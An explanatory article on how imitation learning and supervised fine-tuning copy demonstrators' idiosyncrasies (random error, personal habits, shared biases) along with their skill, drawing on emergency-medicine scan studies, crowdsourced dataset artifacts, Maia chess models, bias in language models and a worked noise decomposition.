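# Separating expert skill from expert idiosyncrasy when imitating human demonstrations

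## What a human demonstration contains

Imitation learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of someone who can already do it. It dates from the late 1980s, when an early self-driving system called ALVINN turned visual input directly into control commands. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) trace its spread into robotics, video games, medical treatment and text generation.

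A *demonstrator* is a person whose recorded actions, answers or labels serve as training examples. Demonstrators who write or label data are usually called *annotators*. *Skill* is the part of a demonstrator's behaviour that makes the result better by the standard of the task. Everything else is *idiosyncrasy*, whether random, personal or common to the whole profession. A program trained to match experts' records learns both, because both appear in the records as decisions the experts made.

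### Several doctors, one scan

A 78-year-old man with heart failure arrives at an emergency department short of breath. His heart failure may have flared up, or he may have a pulmonary embolism, usually a blood clot that has travelled to the lung and blocked an artery. A CT scan with contrast dye will normally find the clot, but it costs money, and a false alarm puts the patient on blood thinners, which can cause bleeding. Four doctors could split evenly on whether to order the scan. The hospital's database records his age, pulse, medical history and whether the doctor ordered a scan, but not the doctor's reason for the decision.

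Doctors differ widely in how often they scan patients for blood clots. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) analysed 1.9 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. Doctors ordered the scan in 3.8% of visits, and 6.9% of the scans found a clot. Across ten groups of doctors sorted by scan rate, the rates ran from 1.7% in the lowest group to 8.2% in the highest. Sicker patients could explain some of that gap but not most of it, because the doctors with higher scan rates found fewer clots per scan, whereas sicker patients would have led them to find more.

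These decisions reflect plenty of skill. Doctors scanned patients with a previous embolism or a recent hospital stay more often than others, and those patients did have more clots. The decisions also reflect at least six things besides skill.

The simplest component is *random error*, a slip that the same expert would not reliably repeat on the same case. Detecting it requires having the expert judge a case more than once. In *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) used records of 102 radiologists who read up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The typical radiologist changed the diagnosis in 21% of cases. For 13 physicians reading X-rays of the lower spine, the figure was 13%. Consistent answers can still be wrong, though. If an expert gets a case right with probability P, two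 independent readings conflict with probability 2P(1−P), which is 18% whether the expert is right nine times in ten or wrong nine times in ten.

Some variation in demonstrations only looks random. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, found that after doctors diagnosed an embolism, they tested later patients for embolism more often for the next ten days, by 1.4 percentage points on an average rate of 9.0%. Ly detected no difference after that. In a dataset without dates, this temporary increase would look random. Ly could not determine whether the extra tests were wasteful or corrected earlier undertesting.

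A *personal habit* is a stable tendency of one expert that other competent experts do not share, such as a low personal threshold for ordering a scan. *Determinants of Computed Tomography Head Scan Ordering for Patients with Low-Risk Headache* reports that individual emergency physicians ordered head scans for anywhere from 0% to 95% of such patients, and that neither years of practice nor training programme explained the spread. However, a doctor with only a few such patients can fall at either end of this range by chance. *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department* (Martini, Monas and Hodgson, 2026) gives a more moderate estimate from 77 physicians at one hospital, where differences between physicians accounted for 2–5% of the variance in imaging decisions. Even this small share means ordering rates differ substantially. For contrast CT, where the typical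 rate is 20%, a physician one standard deviation above the middle has an estimated rate of about 27%, and one standard deviation below, about 14%.

*Shared bias* is a systematic error that most or all experts make in the same direction. For example, cancer raises the risk of clots, and a popular risk score for embolism counts it as a risk factor. Yet Abaluck and colleagues found that doctors scanned patients with a history of prostate cancer slightly less often than other patients (3.7% against 3.8%), although scans of those patients were over 50% more likely to find a clot. Doctors made much the same mistake whether they scanned rarely or often.

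*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) provides a second example. It examines 108,019 visits by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. In some of these visits, the nurse's arrival note mentioned heart failure. After adjustment for other differences, doctors tested for embolism in 8.8% of the visits with the mention and 13.4% of those without it. About the same share of patients in each group proved to have an embolism within 30 days (1.2% with the mention and 1.1% without). The patients may have talked about their hearts and influenced both the nurse and the doctor, but even then, the doctors were responding to something that apparently carried no information about whether a patient had an embolism.

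A *free choice* is a choice among options that are equally good for the task. For example, doctors may listen to the lungs before or after asking about swollen legs, and may type "rule out PE" or a full sentence on the request form. Copying a free choice does little harm in most settings, but blending two can cause harm. If half of a group of drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, a program that outputs their average steering angle hits the tree.

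Experts also take *shortcuts*. For a patient at low estimated risk of pulmonary embolism, the usual rule is to order a cheap blood test, the D-dimer, and to scan only if it comes back positive. *The use of clinical decision rules for pulmonary embolism* reports that a third of the embolism scans at one hospital were done on low-risk patients without a positive blood test. Its authors are unsure why, but mention patient load and the quick, free scans there as possible reasons.

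Doctors at the hospital that Martini and colleagues studied apparently saved effort by ordering fewer contrast CT scans. Contrast CT use fell from 21.8% for a doctor's first patient of the day to 19.6% for the seventeenth, while use of CT without contrast, which needs no injection or kidney check, did not change. Most earlier studies had found more imaging under crowding. Saving effort may therefore add a scan in one hospital and remove one in another, so looking only for missing steps would overlook some shortcuts.

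The sixth component is a *reaction to information that the record omits*. Unlike the other components, it is often skill. The standard risk score for embolism has seven items, and Ly and colleagues could find only four of them in the hospital's electronic records. The missing items included whether the patient was coughing blood and whether a leg showed signs of a clot. A doctor who orders a scan because a patient is coughing blood is doing the job well, but to anyone who has only the database, the doctor seems to treat identical patients differently for no reason.

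### What behavioural cloning rewards

The most direct way to learn from such records is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. The data are N pairs, (s₁, a₁) to (s_N, a_N), where each s is what the database holds about one patient and each a is "scan" or "no scan".

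Training starts from a policy with arbitrary settings, usually the weights of a neural network. For each pair, the training program looks up the probability that the policy currently gives to the action the doctor really took, and takes its logarithm. A probability of 1 scores 0, a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 scores −4.6. The program then adjusts the weights to raise the total:

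$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

This is still a standard objective in robotics. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) states it in this form, averaged over the pairs, and notes that maximising it is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's policy and the learned one. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

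If the policy is flexible enough, the behavioural cloning solution gives each action in a given situation a probability equal to the share of times demonstrators took it there, regardless of whether the action was good. Judging that would require a *reward function*, a rule that scores how good an action or answer is in a given situation, and behavioural cloning doesn't use one. Instead, it assumes that the expert acts optimally, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes.

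The assumption would fail for a doctor who scans 80 of 100 patients with a history of clots, for good reason, and 80 of 100 patients with a harmless chest complaint, out of habit. A policy that guesses 50–50 scores 100 × log 0.5 = −69.3 on either group. Once it has learned the 80% rate, it scores 80 × log 0.8 + 20 × log 0.2 = −50.0 on either group. Learning the habit therefore raises the score by 19.3 points, as much as learning the skilled pattern does.

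Behaviour cloning can favour a habit over a skill because its loss is summed over every state-action pair in the data. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey, 2025) splits this loss by type of behaviour and shows that each type is weighted by its share of the data. If most of a robot's training pairs show an arm reaching for a goal and only a few show it steering round an obstacle, training emphasises reaching. A flexible model with enough data can fit both, but when data or capacity is limited, a tic that appears in every demonstration takes priority over a recovery that appears in one of a thousand.

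Cloning does even worse when the records omit information the expert used. Suppose one in ten patients with identical records is coughing blood, and a careful doctor scans exactly those patients. The policy that scores best on the cloning objective chooses at random, scanning each patient in the group with probability 0.1. A patient who is coughing blood then has a one-in-ten chance of a scan, and nine in ten scans go to patients who are not.

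Pooling data from different doctors has a related effect. If the lowest and highest of the ten Medicare groups contributed equal numbers of otherwise similar patients, and the data did not show which doctor treated each patient, the cloned policy would scan about 5% of the patients, which matches neither group's rate.

*Supervised fine-tuning* is behavioural cloning applied to a language model, using prompts paired with example answers. The situation is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If an annotator opens every answer with the same five-token courtesy, the courtesy contributes five terms to that sum, while the diagnosis that makes the answer useful may contribute only two.

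### Temperature

A trained policy gives probabilities, and something still has to choose. The plainest method is to draw each action as often as the policy predicts it. The alternative is to reshape the probabilities first, using a number τ called the *temperature*. Each probability is raised to the power 1/τ, and division by the total makes the results sum to 1 again:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

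Suppose the policy assigns probability 0.5 to ordering the blood test first, 0.3 to scanning straight away and 0.2 to doing neither. At τ = 1, these probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the three numbers become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. They sum to 0.38, and dividing by that gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the first option approaches 1. At τ = 2, the exponent is one half, and the probabilities move closer together, to 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

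*Low-temperature sampling* means using a τ below 1, so that the most likely options are chosen more often than the model predicts. It works rather like a vote among the demonstrators, and it suppresses rare slips. But the formula uses only the sizes of the probabilities. If the shortcut of scanning straight away had been the option with a 50% probability, lowering τ to 0.5 would have raised that to 66%.

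### Unusual is not the same as wrong

Whether behaviour counts as idiosyncratic depends on the standard of success. Abaluck and colleagues estimated that 84% of doctors scan too much, given their assumptions about the cost of a scan, the benefit of treatment and the rate of false alarms. If each clot found were valued more highly, some of those doctors would no longer count as scanning too much. Even with a fixed standard, rarity is a poor guide to idiosyncrasy. A doctor who scans a prostate cancer patient when most colleagues would not is making an unusual choice that helps find clots. Litvinova and colleagues use the term "wicked" for cases in which the majority of experts give the wrong diagnosis, and both of their datasets contained a considerable number. A method that removes outliers would discard the correct diagnosis in such cases, because only a minority of experts give it.

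A single recorded pair therefore cannot show which part of it was skill, so separating skill from the rest requires more information. Repeated judgments of one case by one expert reveal random error. Comparing several experts on the same case reveals personal habits but not a bias they all share. If the data identify the demonstrators, an analyst can compare each doctor's decisions on different days, which is how Ly isolated the ten-day rise in testing. Sometimes a person already knows about a habit, for example that this hospital skips the blood test, and can flag it before training.

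The last resource is the *outcome*, a later fact that shows whether a decision was good and is recorded independently of the expert's opinion. Outcomes can reveal even a bias that experts share, but they are often missing in the cases where the analyst needs them. For example, a patient nobody scanned has no scan result, so Ly and colleagues counted embolisms diagnosed up to 30 days after the visit.

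## What trained models copy from the people who made their data

Behavioural cloning trains a model to reproduce whatever its demonstrators did regularly, so the model should pick up their habits and shared errors along with their skill. Researchers have looked for this in question-answering datasets, chess programs and chatbots, and have mostly found it, though some results tie a model's behaviour to particular people more firmly than others. The best evidence comes from changing only whose work goes into the training data and measuring how the model changes. A quirk that a model shares with a group of people is weaker evidence, since it may have another source.

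### Recognising the annotator

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three English datasets written by paid crowd workers. For OpenBookQA, 84 workers wrote 5,457 multiple-choice science questions, including the wrong answers. For CommonsenseQA, 132 workers wrote about 11,000 questions on everyday knowledge. For MNLI, 380 workers wrote about 400,000 sentences, each of which had to follow from a given sentence, contradict it, or do neither. A few workers wrote much of the text, and one wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

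The researchers first trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, with and without an ID showing who had written each example. Knowing who wrote a science question can help a model answer it only if the writer has habits that give the answer away, such as making the correct option longer than the others. The researchers then trained BERT without certain annotators' examples, tested it on those examples, and compared the result with the result from a random test set of the same size.

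| Dataset | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID | Change on sets of five unseen annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

Giving the model the writer's ID raised accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p ≈ 0.12). A model may be able to identify the writer without the ID. BERT, trained to name the writer from the text alone, recognised the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91. (F1 combines the share of a writer's examples that the model finds with the share of its attributions to that writer that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Its F1 score was 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA writer and below 0.5 for all the MNLI writers.

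The 23-point drop comes from a test set of only about 44 questions, so its exact size is uncertain, but accuracy fell for all five sets of unseen OpenBookQA annotators. Geva and colleagues also tested whether the unseen annotators had simply written harder questions. They held out each of the most productive writers in turn, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's questions into the training set, removing as many others to keep its size the same. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. If the questions were just hard, a few more examples from the same writer should have made little difference.

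That is causal evidence, because the researchers changed only whose questions the model trained on. But it does not distinguish the effect of a writer's phrasing from that of their favourite subjects. The same change made almost no difference on MNLI, perhaps because MNLI is far larger and its annotators shared the work more evenly.

### Habits that a whole crowd shares

Testing on unseen annotators can reveal personal habits but misses those that all the annotators share. If the instructions contain a sample question, many workers, including new ones, will echo its wording. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) calls this effect ubiquitous in crowdsourcing.

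They also show why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose a task has two labels, "positive" and "negative", and a certain word ought to appear equally often with both. Whenever an annotator thinks of a negative example containing the word, the annotator discards it with probability r and thinks of another. All the positive examples with the word survive, but only a fraction 1−r of the negative ones do. The share of positive labels among the surviving examples with that word is therefore

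$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

The share is one half when r = 0, as it should be, and two thirds when r = 0.5. The formula does not depend on the number of examples, so a dataset ten times as large would have the same imbalance, and a model could learn that imbalance more reliably.

Gardner and colleagues then looked for such words in SNLI, a dataset with the same three labels as MNLI. If no single word predicted the label, each word would appear with each label a third of the time. A great many words did not, including bland ones such as "for" and "to", which appeared too often in examples labelled neutral. To test whether models had learned these patterns, they gave a model trained on SNLI a single word in place of one sentence and left the other blank. Words strongly linked to a label in the data raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points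 more than weakly linked words did. On RTE, a similar dataset, the difference was only 2 points.

This evidence is correlational, since no one retrained the model on data with the imbalance removed. A word like "nobody" might also suggest a contradiction because of its meaning, but that explanation is much less plausible for the words "for" and "to".

### Blunders and personal style in chess

Chess is useful here because chess games record millions of human decisions, and a chess engine can grade every one. The Maia project trained models to predict human moves rather than find the best ones. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes the first nine models. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one narrow range of skill ratings on Lichess, a free chess site.

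The Maia models matched between 46% and 53% of human moves, and each was most accurate on players near the skill level it had trained on. Versions of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, matched 33–41%, and Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself, matched at most 46%. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did. The project defined blunders as moves that cut a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

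A separate network predicted whether a player was about to blunder. It was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, compared with 50% for guessing, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. For positions that many people had faced, another network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of those players had blundered. Some blunders are therefore not random, because many players blunder in the same position. Low-temperature sampling, which helps some chess models outplay the people they learned from, would keep a blunder that most players at that level make.

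Some of Maia's errors also resemble biases that chess writers have described in people. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared the moves recommended by Maia and Leela and found signs in Maia of most of the human biases it checked for, but not of the supposed reluctance to move pieces backwards. Comparing two engines cannot show where a bias came from, but Maia was trained only on human games.

Prediction has since improved. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves on a common test set, compared with 52.0% for its predecessor, Maia-2, and 55.9% for a rival system, Allie. The moves it misses presumably include random errors, choices between equally good moves, and personal habits.

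*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020) modeled players' personal habits by training a separate copy of one Maia model on the games of each of 400 players. On average, a player's own copy matched 4 to 5 percentage points more of that player's moves than the best general Maia did. The method needed many games per player. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.0% for players with 40,000 games, but fell from 52.7% to 49.7% for players with only 1,000. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reduced this requirement by starting from models of similar "prototype" players. According to a later summary, it needs about 20 games.

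The personal copies can also identify players. The researchers took 100 games by an unknown player from the pool of 400, ran every copy on them, and picked the copy that predicted the moves best. This method identified the right player 98.3% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing. A simpler method based only on the size of each player's errors never exceeded 1.4%.

Much of that success comes from openings, which players memorise and repeat. When the researchers ignored the first 30 moves (counting each side's moves separately), accuracy fell to 55% with 100 games and 11% with 10 games. Even 11% is far above chance, and by that stage almost none of the positions had appeared in training.

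The method identified 98.9% of players from their blunders alone. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that mistakes are the most distinctive moves, but in a pool of 400 the improvement over 98.3% amounts to two or three players. The evidence is stronger that people blunder in personal ways and that a model can learn them. This evidence is also causal, because the copies of the model started out identical and differed only in whose games they trained on.

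These players were mostly amateurs, and personal style may be harder to learn from experts. Early attempts by the same researchers to model grandmasters did not produce similar gains. For Lichess players rated above 2500, *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) added to Maia-3 a list of 32 numbers describing each player's style. This improved the average log-probability of the moves played by only 0.41%. For blitz players rated above 3000, Carlson's system improved on Maia-3 by 18.5% before any style information was added, mainly because it could use an engine's calculations. The comparison may understate the effect of style, because 32 numbers can hold much less information than a fully retrained network. Still, it fits the idea that the strongest players differ from Maia's predictions mostly because they calculate better.

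### Copying an error without losing the skill

A model that reproduces a beginner's blunder may or may not have also learned the right move. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Playing Dumb* with Maia-2, a single chess model that takes the player's rating as an input. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered when set to a low rating and played the best move when set to a high one.

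They first trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to detect 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the model's internal activity. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, which barely changed with the rating setting. So the model still represented threats when imitating a player who would miss them.

Next, they retrained only the output layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a move and contains about 8% of its parameters. They used a separate output layer for each concept. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the new layers only on the model's activity at the highest rating setting. An output layer can only reweight the information it receives, so the model's internal activity at the lowest ratings already contained the information needed for the better move.

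The recovery has limits. An output layer trained on one concept did little for positions that required a different one, so Jiao and colleagues did not find a general way to turn weak play into strong play. They also chose positions that Maia-2 could already solve at its highest setting. And because Maia-2 had trained on strong players as well as weak ones, the result does not show that a model could recover knowledge that none of its demonstrators had. It is still unknown whether language models store skill and error in a similar way.

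### Where language models get their biases

Language models learn from two groups of people. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text, mostly from the internet, written by a vast number of people. In *instruction tuning*, a form of supervised fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of instructions with example answers, many written by annotators. Either group could pass on its errors. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer, such as a popular misconception, that a model gives because that answer is likely in its training text.

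Language models also show many of the cognitive biases that psychologists have found in people. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, gave 45 models scenarios covering eight such biases. Average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. Some of the scoring is debatable. In one example, a model must guess which of two people is a therapist and which is an electrician. Picking the one who isn't wearing overalls as the therapist counts as bias, although clothing is real evidence of a person's job. The rates also measure only how common the biases are, so they don't show who passed them on.

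In 2024, Itzhak, Belinkov, Stanovsky and Rosenfeld found that instruction-tuned models often had stronger biases than the same models before tuning, so annotators at first seemed a likely source of the biases. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky then tested that explanation in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), using a method they call *cross-tuning*.

The researchers started with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each model's developers had tuned it on a different instruction dataset. OLMo's was Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations, and T5's was Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers tuned each pretrained model on each dataset separately and repeated all four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. If the biases came from the instruction data, models tuned on Tulu-2 should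 resemble each other, whichever pretrained model they started from.

They measured 32 biases by asking each question in a neutral version and in a version designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, the neutral version asks what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose, and the other version first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where positive scores indicate the usual human bias. Each model has a profile of 32 scores, which they compared to find which models were most alike.

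The profiles grouped more by pretrained model than by instruction data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are tighter and further apart, was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data, and 0.014 for random grouping. The groups are therefore loose, though the pattern is unlikely to be chance. In a more detailed comparison using the score for each scenario, the pretrained model still mattered more (0.066 against 0.034), but the instruction data also had a statistically significant effect. Itzhak and colleagues found the same ordering in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

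This is compatible with the 2024 finding. One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it is logical. On a test using valid arguments, both pretrained models scored close to zero. After their original tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most T5 models still scored positive and most OLMo models still scored negative. Tuning can thus make a bias much stronger, while the pretrained model largely determines its direction.

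The experiment is good causal evidence that swapping these two instruction datasets changes the overall pattern of biases only modestly. It is weaker evidence that the biases came from the people who wrote the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and the researchers did not vary the text alone. The tuning was also lighter than usual. The researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The results from the Llama and Mistral models, which had full fine-tuning, partly address this concern. But neither dataset was designed to contain especially biased annotators, so the experiment cannot rule out that such annotators would have a larger effect.

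### Words that raters prefer

People can also pass on habits by judging text instead of writing it. In *preference tuning*, raters compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. A rater who never writes "delve" might still teach the model to use it by preferring answers that contain it.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve", that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more common in scientific abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no other obvious reason. The words were much rarer in several large collections of human text, so pretraining data seemed an unlikely cause. One popular theory was that the people who rated ChatGPT's responses during training spoke varieties of English in which such words are common, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no support for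 this theory in a collection of texts from different countries, but the collection has only about a million words for most varieties, which is small for studying rare words. They also asked people to compare abstracts with and without the 21 words, but the results were inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have grown wary of "delve".

In their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 write the second halves of nearly 10,000 abstracts, given the first halves. One version had been through instruction and preference tuning, and the other had not. The tuned version used the verb "underscore" about 29 times as often (125 times per million words, against 4). It used 814 words significantly more often than the untuned version did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

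Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire as raters. Participants compared 30 pairs of abstracts written by the tuned Llama. The abstracts in each pair were similar in length, but one had many of the overused words and the other had few. Nearly half the participants were dropped, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. This preference is statistically significant but tiny, even though the pairs were the most extreme that Juzek and Ward could find among 8,710 candidates.

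Juzek and Ward think that training on huge numbers of ratings turns a slight preference for certain words into heavy overuse. That would explain the pattern, but they did not test it by training a model on their ratings. The abstracts in each pair were also separate texts, so they could have differed in other ways that readers liked. And since Llama's developers applied instruction tuning as well as preference tuning, comparing the two versions of the model cannot isolate the effect of the raters. The link between raters and overused words is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational.

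Later papers differ in how confidently they describe the 2024 work. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that it found preference tuning to be the most likely cause. The paper also cites later work by Juzek in which GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" in 24 of 34 languages, which might happen if a preference learned from English ratings carried over to other languages. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that preference tuning may have spread a whole rhetorical figure, the emphatic self-correction, but notes that the 2024 work left the cause open.

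### Style without the accuracy

When ChatGPT was new, developers tried to reproduce it cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that the fine-tuned models acquired ChatGPT's style and became better at following instructions, but fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Targeted tests showed these differences clearly, but crowd workers had trouble telling the models' answers from ChatGPT's, probably because a confident tone is easier to notice than a factual error.

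The 2023 result came from weak base models trained on ordinary chat answers, and it does not hold for imitation in general. Itzhak and colleagues point to LIMA, in which fine-tuning on just 1,000 high-quality examples brought out strong abilities that a model already had from pretraining. In 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on answers from its reasoning model R1, and they became much better at mathematics and coding. Those answers included long worked solutions, so the smaller models could copy a method as well as a style.

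## What disagreement among experts reveals

Models copy both personal habits and shared errors, so it helps to know how much of each the demonstrations contain before trying to remove either. Asking several experts to judge the same cases gives part of the answer, because an analyst can sort their disagreements by kind and measure each kind even when nobody knows which expert was right.

### Bias and noise

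The usual way to sort errors of judgment comes from *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an essay drawn from the 2021 book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The essay compares judgments to shots at a target. Five friends share a rifle and fire one shot each. The team is biased if the shots cluster away from the bull's-eye, and noisy if they scatter. *Bias* is the average error, and *noise* is the variability of the errors.

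For judgments that are numbers, the two add up after squaring. Write each error as the average error b plus a deviation d. The deviations average zero, so when (b + d)² is averaged over all the judgments, the middle term 2bd disappears, leaving

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Noise splits further, as the Los Angeles Review of Books explains in its review of the book:

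$$\text{noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2$$

*Level noise* comes from differences in overall severity, such as one judge giving longer sentences than another on average. *Stable pattern noise* comes from lasting differences in how people react to particular kinds of case, so a generally lenient judge may be harsh on repeat offenders. *Occasion noise* is variation in one person's judgments from one occasion to the next, due to mood, tiredness or the weather. Occasion noise is random error, and the other two kinds are personal habits.

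### Three doctors and three patients

Suppose three doctors read the records of three patients and estimate each patient's percentage chance of a pulmonary embolism. Months later, they read Patient 2's record again without recognising it.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Doctor's average | Patient 2, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 22 | 26 | 30 | 26 | 34 |
| Doctor B | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 26 |
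| Doctor C | 18 | 34 | 50 | 34 | 30 |
| Patient's average | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Total noise comes from the spread within each patient's column in the first reading. For Patient 3, the estimates are 10 below, equal to and 10 above the average, so the squared distances sum to 200. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of doctors, gives a variance of 100. The variances for Patients 1 and 2 are 4 and 16. The three variances average 40, which is the square of the total noise.

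We can then check how well each doctor's general tendency predicts their individual estimates. Doctor C's average is 4 points above the overall average, so we would expect an estimate of 44 for Patient 3, but the actual estimate is 50, a difference of 6 points. Doctor A's estimates are 6 points higher than expected for Patient 1 and 6 lower for Patient 3, Doctor C's are the reverse, and the other five estimates match exactly. The squares of these differences sum to 144. Only four of the nine differences are free to vary once the averages are fixed, so the variance is 144/4 = 36. This variance combines stable pattern noise and occasion noise.

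The second reading separates occasion noise from stable pattern noise. The doctors changed their estimates for Patient 2 by 8, 4 and 4 points, and the average squared change is 32. A difference between two readings has twice the variance of a single reading, so squared occasion noise is 16. Squared stable pattern noise is therefore 36 − 16 = 20.

Finally, the doctors' averages (26, 30 and 34) have a variance of 16. But each average covers only three patients, so a third of the 36, or 12, has leaked into it. Squared level noise is 16 − 12 = 4, and the parts sum correctly: 4 + 20 + 16 = 40. Doctor C looks like someone who overestimates in general, yet general tendencies account for only a tenth of the squared noise. (Real estimates need far more than nine judgments and one repeated case.)

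None of this arithmetic used the right answers, and the table would be the same whether or not the doctors were biased. Suppose follow-up of many similar patients showed that the right figures were 20, 30 and 40. The doctors would then have no bias, and the expected squared error for a doctor from the same pool would be 40. If the right figures were 10, 20 and 30 instead, the bias would be 10 points and the expected squared error would be 100 + 40 = 140.

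Comparing experts with one another can't reveal a bias they all share. Adding the same number to every doctor's estimate for a patient leaves the differences between the doctors unchanged, so a shared error looks just like a fact about the patient. For example, emergency doctors' neglect of prostate cancer as a risk factor for clots would make their estimates for a patient with prostate cancer too low without making them disagree more. Shared errors can also cancel in the overall average, as when all the doctors are 10 points too high on one patient and 10 too low on another, so even someone who has the right answers should check for bias separately in each kind of case.

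*Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* credits Kahneman and his co-authors with the point that noise implies error, but an absence of noise does not imply accuracy. Noise implies error only if each case has one right answer, because people can disagree without anyone being wrong when several answers are equally good.

### How professionals disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to physicians who graded chatbots. HealthBench is a collection of health conversations for testing language models. The part the paper analyzes contains 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether a model's answer met a written criterion, such as one on referring emergencies. Usually two physicians graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

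The physicians differed little in overall leniency. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the grades, and the criterion for 15.8%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variance to pattern noise and occasion noise. That share is too high, because their model had no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad answers. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. When graders mark a case as met or not met, the variance between them is half the probability that two of them disagree, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement over the same case makes up about 60% of it, which is still far more than leniency explains.

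No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of this disagreement is habit and how much is inconsistency. Inconsistency could account for much of it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Unclear conversations are one likely source of disagreement. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians fill gaps in a conversation with different assumptions. However, these tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

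Other groups of experts differ more in their general tendencies. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) examined experts' ratings on H1 Connect, a service that recommends published research. Ratings varied more between judges than between papers, and much of the variation came from judges consistently weighing papers' qualities in their own way.

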